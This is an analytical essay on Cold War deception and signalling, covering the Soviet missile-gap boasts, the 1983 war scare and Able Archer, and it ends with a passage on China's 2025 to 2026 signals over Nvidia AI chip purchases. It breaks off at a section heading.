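Soviet leaders carried out a long deception in the same years as their quarrel with China, which Golitsyn wrongly thought was staged. From 1957 to 1961 they encouraged the world to believe that they were building a large force of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could carry nuclear warheads to the United States in about half an hour. In fact they had almost none. Americans called the supposed Soviet lead the missile gap, and it became an issue in the 1960 presidential election.

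Foreigners could check some of what Khrushchev said about rockets, since anyone with a suitable radio could hear Sputnik pass overhead, but they could not visit a missile factory or launch site. CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* describes the details of strategic weapons programmes as the Soviet Union's most closely held secrets.

### Claims, estimates and launchers

CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) includes a 1968 account of the agency's mistakes by Howard Stoertz, a CIA official. The Soviet side of the record comes mainly from Mihalka's *Soviet Strategic Deception, 1955-1981* (1982), which takes many of its quotations from Horelick and Rush's *Strategic Power and Soviet Foreign Policy* (1965). Rush was the analyst who had noticed Khrushchev's capital letter, and Arnold Horelick was his colleague at RAND. The last column counts the launch pads at Plesetsk in northern Russia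 and excludes test pads in Kazakhstan that crews might have used in an emergency.

| Date | Soviet claim | US estimate | Launchers in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| August to December 1957 | A tested missile can reach any part of the world. After Sputnik: "We now have all the rockets we need" | Possibly 500 ICBMs between mid-1960 and mid-1961 | None |
| February 1959 | ICBMs are in "serial production" | Somewhat later dates for the build-up | None |
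| November 1959 to February 1960 | Enough rockets and warheads to wipe out "all of our probable opponents" | 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961 | One |
| August to September 1960 | The Soviet Union is "superior" in ICBMs | For mid-1961: CIA 150, Air Force 200, Army and Navy 50 | One or two |
| June to September 1961 | Threats over Berlin, with talk of a 100-megaton bomb | 50 to 100 in June, 10 to 25 in September | About four |

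The CIA's figure of 150 was nearly forty times too high, and even the lowest figure, 50, was more than ten times too high. Forecasts for later years were more accurate because the Soviet Union eventually deployed better missiles. According to *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the agencies had expected between 200 and 700 ICBMs by mid-1963. The Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963) put the number of operational launchers in October 1963 at 105 to 120.

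### How real rockets supported false numbers

Horelick and Rush described the boasts as an attempt to deceive the West by using strategic weapons for political ends. Soviet leaders began with achievements nobody could dispute. They announced the ICBM test in late August 1957, and in October a rocket of the same type put Sputnik into orbit. In *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, Ryan and Keeley quote President Eisenhower's aide Andrew Goodpaster, who recalled that the president did not consider the satellite itself a threat but cared about what it revealed about Soviet long-range missiles. Eisenhower's inference was sound, but a launch into orbit shows only that a country can build a powerful rocket, and is little evidence of how many it has.

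The claims then progressed as a reader would expect if the programme were going well. Khrushchev began to talk about production in November 1958, the same month he gave the Western allies six months to leave West Berlin. At the party congress early in 1959, his defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, thanked those who had equipped the armed forces with ICBMs. By the end of the year Khrushchev was talking about stockpiles.

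Soviet leaders avoided giving a number that anyone could test. When Americans suggested in 1959 that the Soviets had few ICBMs, Khrushchev replied that it was better to count the money in one's own pocket than in the other fellow's. A later Soviet reply to CIA director Allen Dulles gave the number of rockets only as "Enough!" In November 1959 Khrushchev told journalists that one factory had produced 250 rockets with hydrogen warheads in a year, but he did not mention their range. Soviet factories were making shorter-range missiles that could hit Western Europe, so a boast about "rockets" could be true even if few of them could reach the United States.

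Two American writers, Aspin and Lee, argued in 1980 that Soviet leaders were merely proud of their strategic missiles in general, including shorter-range ones. Mihalka rejects this because the Soviets put so much emphasis on intercontinental range. He is right about the speeches of early 1959, which named ICBMs explicitly. The vaguer boasts fit Aspin and Lee's reading better, but would have been less alarming without the explicit ones.

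Malinovsky also explained away the missing evidence by saying that launch positions were far easier to hide than airfields. This was misleading about the first Soviet ICBM, the R-7, which was huge, burned liquid oxygen and travelled by rail. An American who accepted his argument could find no launchers and still believe there were hundreds, much as believers in a staged Sino-Soviet split could fit any event into their theory. The Soviets built no dummy missiles to support their story, even though their own military writers recommended it. Mihalka suggests that they underestimated American reconnaissance aircraft, or that the people making the claims never gave orders to the people who could have built the dummies.

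The timing suggests the deception was deliberate. American intelligence later concluded that Moscow had decided sometime in 1958 to deploy only a few R-7s and wait for a better missile. If so, Khrushchev started boasting of production at about the time his government cut its plans, so optimism can't explain the claims. His son Sergei, a missile engineer, later recalled asking his father how he could talk of turning out rockets like sausages when the country had only two or three. Khrushchev answered that the important thing was for the Americans to believe it, because that would prevent an attack.

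The British analyst's 1943 rule that Goebbels would not promise Germans an imaginary weapon would have failed with Khrushchev's missile claims. Khrushchev made these claims to Soviet citizens too, but they expected the missiles to sit unused in remote forests, so he could deceive them for years at little risk.

### Why the American agencies disagreed

The boasts were only one cause of the overestimates, and probably not the main one. Stoertz lists several others, including Sputnik, Soviet success with shorter-range missiles and the collapse of an earlier scare about bombers. At an air display in July 1955, the Soviets flew 29 heavy bombers past the stand in three groups, though by later estimates only ten were operational. American analysts projected a large fleet. When it did not appear, they presumed that Moscow was spending the money on missiles instead, which contributed to the missile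 overestimates.

US analysts were misled even though they knew in general terms that the Soviets might deceive them. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Deception* (1957), an estimate by several agencies, appeared three months before the first Soviet ICBM claim.

Sherman Kent, who ran the office that drafted the national estimates, explained the difficulty in a February 1961 note that the CIA never issued. By monitoring Soviet test flights, analysts had learned the missile's range and a good deal about its accuracy and warhead, but the evidence on production and deployment was "fragmentary and equivocal". Kent would have preferred to give no numbers, but he thought he had to because the ICBM was the one threat the United States could not answer. A wide range of numbers, with a plain statement that nobody had seen a deployed missile, would have been more honest, but defence planners had to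 decide how many missiles of their own to order.

CIA (1961) gave technical reasons why informed people could disagree. Large missiles were new to both countries, nobody knew how long it took to deploy them in quantity, and the two sides might use them differently, so American experience was a doubtful guide. The Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, a 1960 estimate, therefore set out three possible Soviet programmes, and the Army and Navy backed programme C.

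The services also had money at stake. The Air Force competed with the Army and Navy for funds, and a large Soviet force was a reason to give it more heavy bombers and land-based ICBMs, which it operated. In November 1959 the head of Air Force intelligence predicted that the Soviets would have 250 ICBMs by mid-1961 and 800 by mid-1963, according to the history site Weapons and Warfare. Gresham says the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the Air Force's nuclear weapons, used inflated numbers as it pressed for a far larger force of the new Minuteman missile.

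Those interests fit the order of the estimates, with the Air Force at the top and the Army and Navy at the bottom, but they cannot explain the error that all the agencies shared. The CIA overestimated even though it had no missiles to buy, and the Army and Navy estimates were far too high even though both services had every reason to go low. James Schlesinger, a RAND analyst who later became secretary of defense, offered a better explanation, which the National Institute for Public Policy (2024) summarises. He thought that Americans suffered from a "Pearl Harbor complex" and assumed that Soviet planners shared their strategic values. Americans most feared a surprise ICBM attack, so they expected Moscow to build the force needed for one.

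Stoertz's account supports him. The estimators counted the American bases that a Soviet first strike would have to hit, saw that these bases would be most exposed in 1961, and concluded that Moscow would hurry to exploit this. Ambassador Kirk had made a similar mistake in 1950 when he worked out the logical time for China to fight. Both Kirk and the estimators reasoned carefully, but from guesses about the other side's aims.

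Politicians then repeated the figures, and Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* is fairly lenient about his numbers because they came from estimates that the intelligence agencies lowered only later.

### The photographs of 1961

From 1956, American U-2 aircraft photographed parts of the Soviet Union. They found no large force of ICBMs, but the estimators decided that this did not rule one out. Whether they were right depends on how much of the country the photographs covered. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large force was spread over 30 separate sites and that the photographs covered 2 percent of the places where a site might be. The chance of missing all 30 would be 0.98 to the power of 30, or about 55 percent, so finding none would be only weak evidence against a large force. With 50 percent coverage,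 the chance would be about one in a billion, or about 3 percent if the sites were clustered in five areas, each photographed entirely or not at all.

The Soviets shot down a U-2 on 1 May 1960, and Eisenhower stopped the flights. In August the United States recovered the first film from Corona, a secret series of photographic satellites, though cloud and mechanical failures spoiled many of the early missions. In March 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NIE 11-8-61* (1961) recorded that the new secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, was extremely interested in having all the evidence re-examined. In June the agencies still estimated that the Soviets had 50 to 100 launchers. By September clearer satellite pictures had covered many of the suspected sites, and Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for Britain and the United States, had reported that Khrushchev was bluffing.

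The Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* gives the text of the September estimate, in which analysts used new information to make a "sharp downward revision" to between 10 and 25 long-range missile launchers. The same information strongly supported their existing estimate of the medium-range missiles aimed at Europe, so they had been badly wrong only about the missiles aimed at America.

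Eisenhower was rightly sceptical that the Soviet missile force was large, but his agencies were still giving him estimates in the hundreds. Stoertz dates the discovery that these estimates were wrong to 1961. This contradicts Mihalka, who writes that the administration knew Moscow had decided against a large force, and popular histories, which often say that Eisenhower had known the truth all along from the U-2 pictures.

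### A false number and a real intention

When Khrushchev said that the Soviet Union would wipe out any country that attacked it, he was claiming both that he had the missiles to do it and that he would retaliate. He did not have enough missiles to wipe out the United States, but he probably did intend to retaliate. An analyst who discovered in 1961 that Khrushchev had lied about the missiles still had no good reason to dismiss his threat to retaliate, and Soviet medium-range missiles and bombers could have killed millions of people in Western Europe.

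Claims about capability and claims about intentions need different evidence. Photographs can show how many launchers exist on a given day, but they could not have shown whether Khrushchev would fight over Berlin. In 1950 American officials had faced the opposite problem, since they knew China had an army near Korea but doubted that Beijing would use it. A false claim about capability is easier to expose, although it may take years, because the missiles either exist or don't. A speaker who doesn't act on a stated intention may have lied or may have changed his mind.

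In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, announced that American nuclear forces were far stronger than the Soviet ones. Rodion Malinovsky, the Soviet defense minister, answered in January 1962 that Kennedy had once admitted the two sides were equal. In May 1962 Khrushchev insisted that the Soviet side was stronger, but he now counted all the "peace-loving peoples on earth" as part of it.

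By then the boasts had harmed the Soviet Union. Khrushchev had given Americans who wanted more missiles their best argument, and the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. According to Mihalka, Nazi Germany had the same problem in the late 1930s. Exaggerated reports of German air power were pushing Britain to rearm, so Germany began feeding the British lower figures. Khrushchev made no similar change until the U-2 affair of 1960, when he began to speak more about the catastrophe nuclear war would bring to both sides.

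Khrushchev's boasts were only partly to blame for the American build-up. Kennedy continued it after September 1961, when he knew that the missile gap was imaginary, and the Air Force would have asked for Minutemen in any case. The boasts may also have made Moscow's enemies more cautious for a few years, at very little cost. But they left Khrushchev weaker once the Americans could count Soviet missiles, and he tried to make up the difference by secretly sending medium-range missiles to Cuba in 1962. His successors built more ICBMs, and had more than 1,400 launchers by 1970.

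### What moved the White House over Berlin

Khrushchev made many of his missile claims during the Berlin crisis, when he twice demanded that the Western allies give up their position in the city. Katagiri and Min (2018), in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, used more than 18,000 declassified documents from 1958 to 1963 to measure which Soviet signals affected American judgements of Khrushchev's willingness to use force.

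They compared three kinds of signal. For public statements, they used translations by the FBIS, which recorded about five Soviet items on Berlin a day. For private statements, they used classified State Department cables, many of which reported conversations with Soviet officials. For material acts, they searched *New York Times* articles and found 91 hostile events. In 81 of these, East German or Soviet forces stopped military convoys or other transport. The rest included the building of the Berlin Wall and seven nuclear or missile tests. They used White House papers to judge how worried the president and his advisers were.

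Katagiri and Min divided the documents into 300-word passages and coded about 1,900 of them by hand for whether they expressed Soviet readiness to use force or American concern about it. They trained a random forest, a program that combines the predictions of many decision trees, to classify the other 35,000. Then they tested whether White House papers expressed more concern in weeks with more Soviet threats, controlling for the level of concern in earlier weeks.

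Acts had the largest effect, followed by private statements and then public ones. In an April 2018 draft, whose figures differ slightly from the published ones, one more hostile act eventually raised the number of papers expressing worry by 12 to 15 percent of its weekly average. A private threat from a senior Soviet official raised it by 5 to 8 percent, and a public one by 2 to 3 percent, which was too small to distinguish from zero. If public threats are more believable because leaders suffer for abandoning them, they should have had a larger effect than private ones.

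Katagiri and Min attribute the difference to noise. A public speech has to address listeners at home, in allied countries and in Washington, so the public statements varied more in how threatening they were, and the few that mattered were hard to pick out. This is plausible, but the cables had another advantage because diplomats chose what to report and addressed it to people in Washington who had to read it, whereas the FBIS translated nearly everything. The weekly comparison also cannot fully separate the effect of a Soviet threat from that of whatever else alarmed the White House that week. The worst months of 1961, when a public threat should have mattered most, included too few weeks to estimate the effects.

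Katagiri and Min measured threats to use force over Berlin, so their study does not show how much the missile boasts influenced anyone. They write that they concentrated on intentions because American officials had a much clearer picture of Soviet capabilities, which were easier to spy on. That was not true of ICBMs between 1957 and 1961. The missile tests they count as acts were real, but some conclusions Americans drew from Soviet testing were wrong by a factor of forty.

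The study also measured what the White House believed, and a false message can still persuade. Before the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev sent Kennedy a private message that no missile capable of reaching the United States would go to Cuba. On 11 September 1962, the Soviet news agency Tass said publicly that Moscow had no need to put such weapons in any other country. The first ship carrying medium-range missiles had reached Cuba three days earlier, so a change of mind cannot explain why Soviet actions here differed from Soviet statements.

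## The Soviet war scare of the early 1980s

Between 1981 and 1984 Soviet leaders warned with growing urgency that the United States was preparing for nuclear war. American satellites had eventually been able to check Khrushchev's boasts of strength, twenty years earlier, by counting his missiles, but they could not check whether these leaders were as afraid as they claimed. American intelligence agencies concluded in May 1984 that the alarm was mainly a campaign to influence Western opinion. In 1990 a presidential board found that the agencies had been far too sure of this, and historians still disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were.

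### Public warnings and secret orders

The warnings were obviously useful to Moscow, which wanted Western voters to stop NATO from stationing American Pershing II and cruise missiles in Western Europe from late 1983. NATO planned the deployment in answer to Soviet SS-20 missiles aimed at its members, and large crowds in West Germany and elsewhere were demonstrating against it.

Benjamin Fischer's *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997), a study for the CIA's history centre, divides the scare into a largely hidden phase from 1981 and a public one in 1983. After President Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in March 1983, Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, called him insane and a liar. Soviet media compared Reagan to Hitler and accused him of fanning the flames of war. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people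 on board, and relations worsened further.

The hidden phase had begun in May 1981, when Andropov, still head of the KGB, told a closed meeting of its officers that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. The KGB and military intelligence would watch for signs of it in a joint programme called RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". According to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, stations abroad received their first instructions that November.

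*The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) describes the signs the officers were supposed to look for, including unusually full car parks at government buildings in Washington, blood drives, museums closing to evacuate their collections, large transfers of money to Swiss banks and the mass slaughter of livestock. A computer model was supposed to combine such reports with other data. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) reports that the model held 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors, and that it calculated that by 1984 Soviet power had fallen to 45 percent of American power.

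Andropov's orders to his own spies are better evidence of fear than a speech to West Germans, because he did not expect foreigners to read them. Their secrecy rules out an attempt to influence foreigners, but Andropov could still have had domestic political motives. Gordievsky suspected that RYaN was an internal political ploy, and two CIA officials later suggested that Andropov had played up the threat to win the army's support for his bid to succeed Leonid Brezhnev.

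Andropov also sounded calmer in private. In July 1981, two months after his speech to the KGB, he told Erich Mielke, the head of East Germany's secret police, that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war". He thought the Americans wanted enough superiority to checkmate the Soviet Union without fighting. He may have exaggerated in May to make his officers work harder, or he may have thought an attack unlikely but worth watching for, since his generation remembered Hitler's surprise attack in 1941.

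### Able Archer

Every autumn NATO held Able Archer, a command-post exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons by exchanging messages, without moving any troops. According to the National Security Archive (2016), a Washington research group that gets secret documents declassified, the 1983 scenario had NATO's commanders unable to stop an invasion. They requested and received permission for "initial limited use of nuclear weapons", launched the imaginary strike on 9 November, and launched a larger one when the first failed.

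A British intelligence summary published by the National Security Archive (2025) lists what was new in that year's exercise. NATO had substantially changed the message formats for going from conventional to nuclear war. Earlier exercises had started at general alert, but this one was preceded by messages that moved imaginary forces from normal readiness to general alert. Some American aircraft also taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. But the White House kept Reagan, his vice president and the Joint Chiefs of Staff out of the exercise to make clear that it was only a rehearsal.

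On the evening of 2 November, Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany went on heightened alert. Each regiment was to arm one squadron and have it ready within 30 minutes. If the order applied to the whole force, it would have covered at least 108 aircraft. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, read the intercepted order on 5 November. His commander asked whether to raise the alert level of American forces, and Perroots advised him to wait.

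Perroots did not learn until December that the Soviet 4th Air Army, in Poland, had also gone on alert, with "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". He later wrote that he wasn't sure what he would have advised had he known. The Soviet air forces had stopped nearly all flying, but American analysts could attribute this to the 7 November holiday marking the Bolshevik Revolution. The State Department printed Perroots's account in 2021 in an appendix to its official history titled *Editorial Note*. It removed those pages in 2025 after the CIA won a court case over the original.

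Much of the later argument draws on evidence that nobody in Washington had at the time:

| Evidence | When American analysts had it | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet speeches and articles | As they appeared | Whether the speakers believed them |
| Alert in East Germany | 4 November 1983 | Why commanders had ordered it |
| Alert of the 4th Air Army | 2 December 1983 | Whether political leaders knew of it |
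| British reporting based on Gordievsky | By spring 1984 | How far the fear reached beyond the KGB |
| Gordievsky's full account, with KGB documents | October 1985 | He knew nothing of the air force alert |
| East German, Czechoslovak and some Soviet records | After the Cold War | Most KGB files remain closed |

### The estimate of May 1984

American analysts had largely made up their minds before they wrote a formal estimate. A December 1983 CIA paper, available from the National Security Archive, described Moscow as "playing up" the danger of war. The CIA's *Monthly Forecast and Warning Report* records a regular warning meeting at which participants compared the war talk to Soviet campaigns of the 1920s and late 1940s, which they thought had been more manipulative than fearful. One participant disagreed strongly.

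US intelligence agencies gave their joint view in the Director of Central Intelligence's *Implications of Recent Soviet Military-Political Activities* (1984), a Special National Intelligence Estimate drafted by Fritz Ermarth, the national intelligence officer for the Soviet Union. They believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders saw no "genuine danger of imminent conflict or confrontation" with the United States.

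Their best argument was that the Soviet Union had not brought all its forces to readiness, as a country expecting an attack would. Ermarth later explained, in remarks quoted by the National Security Archive, that the CIA had so many Soviet military "cook books" that it could tell real preparations from commanders "just rattling their pots and pans". Soviet diplomats also did not sound afraid, and Moscow had passed up several chances for a confrontation. For example, it did not retaliate when a Soviet tanker hit a mine off Nicaragua in March 1984.

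The drafters also doubted that the recent Soviet military activities had a common cause. They thought each had a military or political purpose that was enough to explain it. Commanders plan large exercises months or years ahead, so those of spring 1984 could hardly have been a response to events of the previous autumn.

"Implications of Recent Soviet Military-Political Activities", the 1984 US intelligence estimate, is less convincing about Able Archer. It argues that by alerting only selected air units, Moscow had "clearly revealed" that it did not think an attack possible. This assumes that frightened commanders would have alerted everything, but they might have held back for fear of provoking the attack. In 1950 China had hidden its preparations near the Yalu, and officials who were reassured by the lack of visible preparation were wrong. The estimate never specifies which defensive steps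 a worried but cautious Soviet command would have taken, so it cannot show that those steps were missing. It also acknowledges that nobody had yet compared Soviet moves in detail with the American exercises and reconnaissance flights that might have prompted them.

The estimate was narrower than its reputation suggests. It denied that Soviet leaders expected war soon, but accepted that the American build-up seriously worried them over the longer term. It also said the propaganda might have made the Soviet army and security services anxious. Deep in the text, it said it was "conceivable" that the talk reflected a real worry about an attack in the near future, but a reader who stopped at the key judgements would have missed this.

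### A useful fear can be a real one

According to the estimate, Soviet officials had "deliberately manipulated" talk of nuclear war to justify military spending at home and influence Western voters. They probably had, but a fear can be useful to the people who express it and still be sincere. Leaders who feared the Pershing II missile had even more reason than cynical ones to frighten West Germans, who might then refuse to host it.

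Bayes' rule shows how much discovering a motive should change an analyst's mind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that frightened leaders would run such a campaign with probability 0.9, and that an analyst at first puts the probability that unafraid leaders would do so at 0.3. The campaign is then three times as likely if the leaders are afraid as if they are not. If the analyst then realises how much the campaign could help to block the missiles and raises the second figure to 0.8, the ratio falls to about 1.1. The campaign is now very weak evidence of fear, but it is still not evidence against it.

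The ratio would fall below 1 only if frightened leaders were less likely to speak out than unafraid ones. Leaders who expected an attack within days might keep quiet so they could prepare unnoticed, but this is unlikely to apply to a campaign that lasted for years. The same limit applies to other useful alarms, including China's warnings that people could lose control of AI.

American officials made the same mistake with an ally. In the spring of 1984, after Gordievsky's reports had alarmed the Foreign Office, the British ambassador visited the State Department to discuss the scare. The official who briefed the department beforehand gave a sceptical account designed to "discourage the British". Some Americans suspected that the British were using the scare to get Reagan to soften his language and delay the missiles. The British may have wanted that, but they also had a well-placed source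 inside the KGB.

In June the CIA's director, William Casey, sent Reagan a memorandum that took a better approach. He advised separating "political blustering" from acts that required large sacrifices. The Soviet army had stopped lending its trucks for the harvest and delayed troop rotations, and the government had converted tractor plants to tank production. These measures angered soldiers and consumers, and Casey thought they added "a dimension of genuineness" to the Soviet warnings.

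The costs showed that Moscow was serious about readiness, but not whether it feared an attack that year or was preparing for a more dangerous decade. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the General Staff, had wanted better civil defence and faster modernisation in any case. Reagan found the list "really scary". His national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, wondered why the Soviets had not raised a real fear through diplomatic channels. Andropov had done so to some extent in June 1983, when he told Averell Harriman, a former American ambassador, that war might come through miscalculation rather than evil intent. However, that is a different fear from that of a planned attack.

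### The review of 1990

The agencies repeated their judgement in August 1984 in nearly the same words. Perroots, who went on to head the Defense Intelligence Agency, remained unhappy with it and sent a letter of protest when he retired in January 1989. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders with access to secret files, then spent a year on the question. It read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. The National Security Archive obtained the board's report in 2015, after a twelve-year effort.

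The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990) that Soviet leaders had believed an American first strike was becoming more likely, perhaps under cover of an exercise. The board thought the United States "may have inadvertently placed" its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger".

The board's criticism of the method is more persuasive than its conclusion about the Kremlin. It thought the 1984 analysts should have set out three explanations in full: Soviet leaders were using propaganda to stop the new missiles, rival factions were exaggerating the threat for their own ends, or the leaders really believed that the United States was seeking the ability to strike first. It also thought the analysts should have estimated how likely each explanation was and how dangerous it would be to reject it wrongly. The board called this a comparative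 risk assessment.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance the fear was real was only 1 in 20. Dismissing a real fear might contribute to a war, a loss of 1,000 units, while taking a false one seriously would mean quieter exercises and reassuring messages, a loss of 10 units. The expected loss is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 from dismissing the fear and 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 from taking it seriously. On these figures, the president should act on the fear if its probability is above about 1 percent. U. Alexis Johnson reasoned in much the same way in 1950, when he thought Zhou Enlai was probably bluffing but wanted to keep American troops out of North Korea anyway.

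The calculation works only for responses that give up little. Cancelling the Pershing II would have lost far more than 10 units if the Soviets were pretending, and would have rewarded them for it. Reagan thought of a smaller response a week after Able Archer. He wrote in his diary on 18 November 1983 that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that Washington ought to tell them nobody intended to attack them. In 1988 McFarlane recalled instead that Reagan believed the Soviets were either paranoid or faking, and that the United States should ignore them in both cases. The diary is the better source because Reagan wrote it at the time.

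The board had "little doubt" that Able Archer had genuinely worried the Soviets, though it had interviewed no Soviet officials and based part of its confidence on information that arrived after 1984. Its criticism of the analysts' methods would hold even if the Soviets had not been afraid, because analysts who correctly think something is unlikely should still tell the president how bad it would be if they were wrong.

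### Where Fischer and Miles part

Fischer and Miles disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Fischer thinks the Soviet fear was real, but does not believe the superpowers were in a crisis likely to end in nuclear war. Miles denies that Able Archer nearly caused a nuclear war, but agrees that RYaN grew out of real security concerns. Fischer also finds that the Kremlin exploited the scare at home, and sees this as consistent with the fear being real.

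Part of Fischer's case rests on American operations that few analysts in Washington knew about. From February 1981 American bombers flew towards Soviet airspace at irregular intervals and turned away at the last minute. That summer 83 allied warships sailed through the waters between Greenland and Britain, jamming radar and keeping radio silence to avoid detection. In the spring of 1983 carrier aircraft practised a bombing run over a Soviet-held island north of Japan. RYaN began three months after the first flights, which does not prove that the flights caused it, but Soviet commanders had good reason to worry that they might not see an attack coming.

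Miles relies on East German, Czechoslovak and Soviet records and on interviews with retired officials. In a report written before Able Archer, the East German military accurately described the exercise's scenario and noted that the nuclear part did not reflect NATO's view of the real situation. An East German spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. The Politburo had held an emergency meeting the day after the airliner was shot down, but its first two meetings after the exercise dealt mainly with domestic matters. Andropov was too ill to attend, but his bodyguards recalled no urgent visits to his bedside.

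The two historians differ most over RYaN. Fischer cites Yuri Shvets, a former KGB officer in Washington, who wrote that cables from the programme went into daily briefing books for the Politburo. Miles calls RYaN an unfinished research project that nobody would have trusted with a decision about war. A month before Able Archer, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence said that the programme's "central and fundamental decisions" had not yet been made, and the KGB and its allies did not settle the list of 292 indicators until 1986. The two accounts may describe different halves of the programme, since an unfinished computer model would not have stopped officers abroad from sending alarming cables or leaders from reading them.

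Fischer and Miles also give Gordievsky's account different weight. Fischer relies heavily on him for the history of RYaN, but acknowledges that no document supports his specific claims about Able Archer. Gordievsky remembered an urgent telegram of 8 or 9 November about an alert at American bases, but nobody has found it in the archives. Miles doubts that the telegram meant what Gordievsky thought. But Miles's witnesses are mostly retired Soviet officers, who might not want to admit they had panicked over an exercise.

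The air force alert is the hardest evidence to interpret, partly because the dates are uncertain. Miles argues that the Soviets lifted it on 9 November, the day NATO's simulated nuclear strikes began, and that frightened commanders would not have done so. But according to the board's report, as Jones and colleagues summarise it, the Soviets suspended normal flights until 10 November, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. The start date of the exercise is also disputed. Perroots thought it began on 3 November, British intelligence dated it from the 2nd, and Miles dates it from the 7th. Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017), a letter by Nate Jones of the National Security Archive, rejects the British dates, citing an American air force report. If Miles is right, the alert began five days before the exercise that supposedly prompted it.

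In February 1984, a writer in a confidential Soviet General Staff journal said that NATO's recent exercises were hard to distinguish from real preparations for a large attack. This evidence does not depend on Gordievsky or on anyone's memory. Because the journal was confidential, the writer was not trying to influence Western voters, though he may have wanted more money for the army. The National Security Archive (2018) finds no evidence that a Soviet launch was imminent, but ample evidence that the confrontation had raised the risk of war by miscalculation.

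The evidence suggests that Soviet leaders really feared what American superiority might lead to, and that their air forces took precautions in November 1983. It does not show that anyone in the Politburo expected an attack that week. The 1984 estimate was therefore probably right about the narrow question of imminent war, but it was too quick to treat the rest as theatre. A later CIA paper more frankly admitted uncertainty about how far the scare was a real fear of war and how far Soviet agencies had created or used it for their own ends.

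### How RYaN could produce its own alarm

RYaN required KGB stations to report alarming information even if their officers doubted it. Gordievsky's colleagues in London ignored the demands until they realised that Moscow was serious. In the summer of 1983 they sent reports that he later thought might have added to Moscow's fear, although he had never believed in the threat. The advisory board described a cycle in which the reports made leaders more anxious, which led them to demand more.

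This could happen with no change in American policy. Suppose 50 stations each watch 20 indicators, and each indicator has a 2 percent chance of occurring in any week for an innocent reason. Moscow will receive about 20 warnings in an ordinary week. If it doubles the list of indicators because it is worried, it will receive about 40. Moscow could correct for this only if it knew how many warnings to expect in peacetime, and in 1983 RYaN was too new for anyone to know.

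The reporting rule also kept Moscow from learning whether its officers on the spot took the danger seriously, which it badly needed to know. Officers who had to pass on everything would send the same cable whether they believed it or not. Had they been allowed to use their judgement, a warning would have been evidence that somebody on the spot was worried.

The Soviet missile defence forces gave their officers more room for judgement than RYaN's rules gave KGB officers in London, who were not allowed to dismiss an alarm as false. On 26 September 1983 the forces' new satellite system reported a mass launch of American missiles. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, decided at once that the alarm was false, and the General Staff accepted his word. Miles takes this as a sign that Soviet commanders did not expect an attack.

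## Beijing's messages about Nvidia chips, 2025 to 2026

Outsiders waited years to read the secret orders behind the Soviet war scare. China's handling of Nvidia's AI chips has been easier to follow because Chinese buyers talk to reporters and Nvidia, as an American company, has to publish its sales. Analysts can therefore compare most of Beijing's statements about the chips with what officials and companies did in the same weeks.

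Nvidia made the H20, the weaker of the two chips in dispute, for the Chinese market after the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips in 2023. Washington banned H20 sales as well in April 2025 but allowed them again in July. By the end of that month, Nvidia had ordered 300,000 H20 chipsets from its manufacturer, TSMC, according to *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞*, a Chinese-language report from the German broadcaster DW. The far more capable H200 was the most powerful AI chip on the market until late 2024, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026).

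| Date | Public statement | Action |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | China's cyberspace regulator summons Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in the H20 | Washington had lifted its ban on H20 sales two weeks earlier |
| August 2025 | Nvidia denies that its chips have backdoors or kill switches | Chinese authorities privately discourage firms from using H20s |
| December 2025 | President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell H200s to China | Beijing restricts purchases over the following months |
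| May 2026 | Nvidia's finance chief does not know whether China will allow any imports | Washington has approved ten Chinese buyers, but Nvidia has no H200 revenue from China |
| July 2026 | A Chinese embassy spokesperson calls Beijing's position on US chip exports consistent | Officials tell Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they may buy limited numbers |
| 5 November 2026 | Two Chinese ministries do not answer Reuters' questions | About 600,000 H200s are waiting in Hong Kong |
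| 9 to 16 November 2026 | The *Global Times* suggests that the scandal around Nvidia's chief executive is a "witch hunt" | Jensen Huang resigns, and Washington restricts Chinese use of chips in other countries |
| 17 November 2026 | China's Commerce Ministry warns of countermeasures | Nvidia discloses that it has stopped shipping H200s to China |
| 24 November 2026 | The *Global Times* urges China to "remain vigilant" after Huang's return | The Commerce Ministry extends a pause in its ban on mineral exports |

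The *Global Times*, which speaks only for its editors, uses the strongest language in the table. Officials privately communicated the decisions that mattered most to Chinese buyers, the August 2025 guidance and the limits on H200s, and the public learned of them from leaks.

### The backdoor allegation

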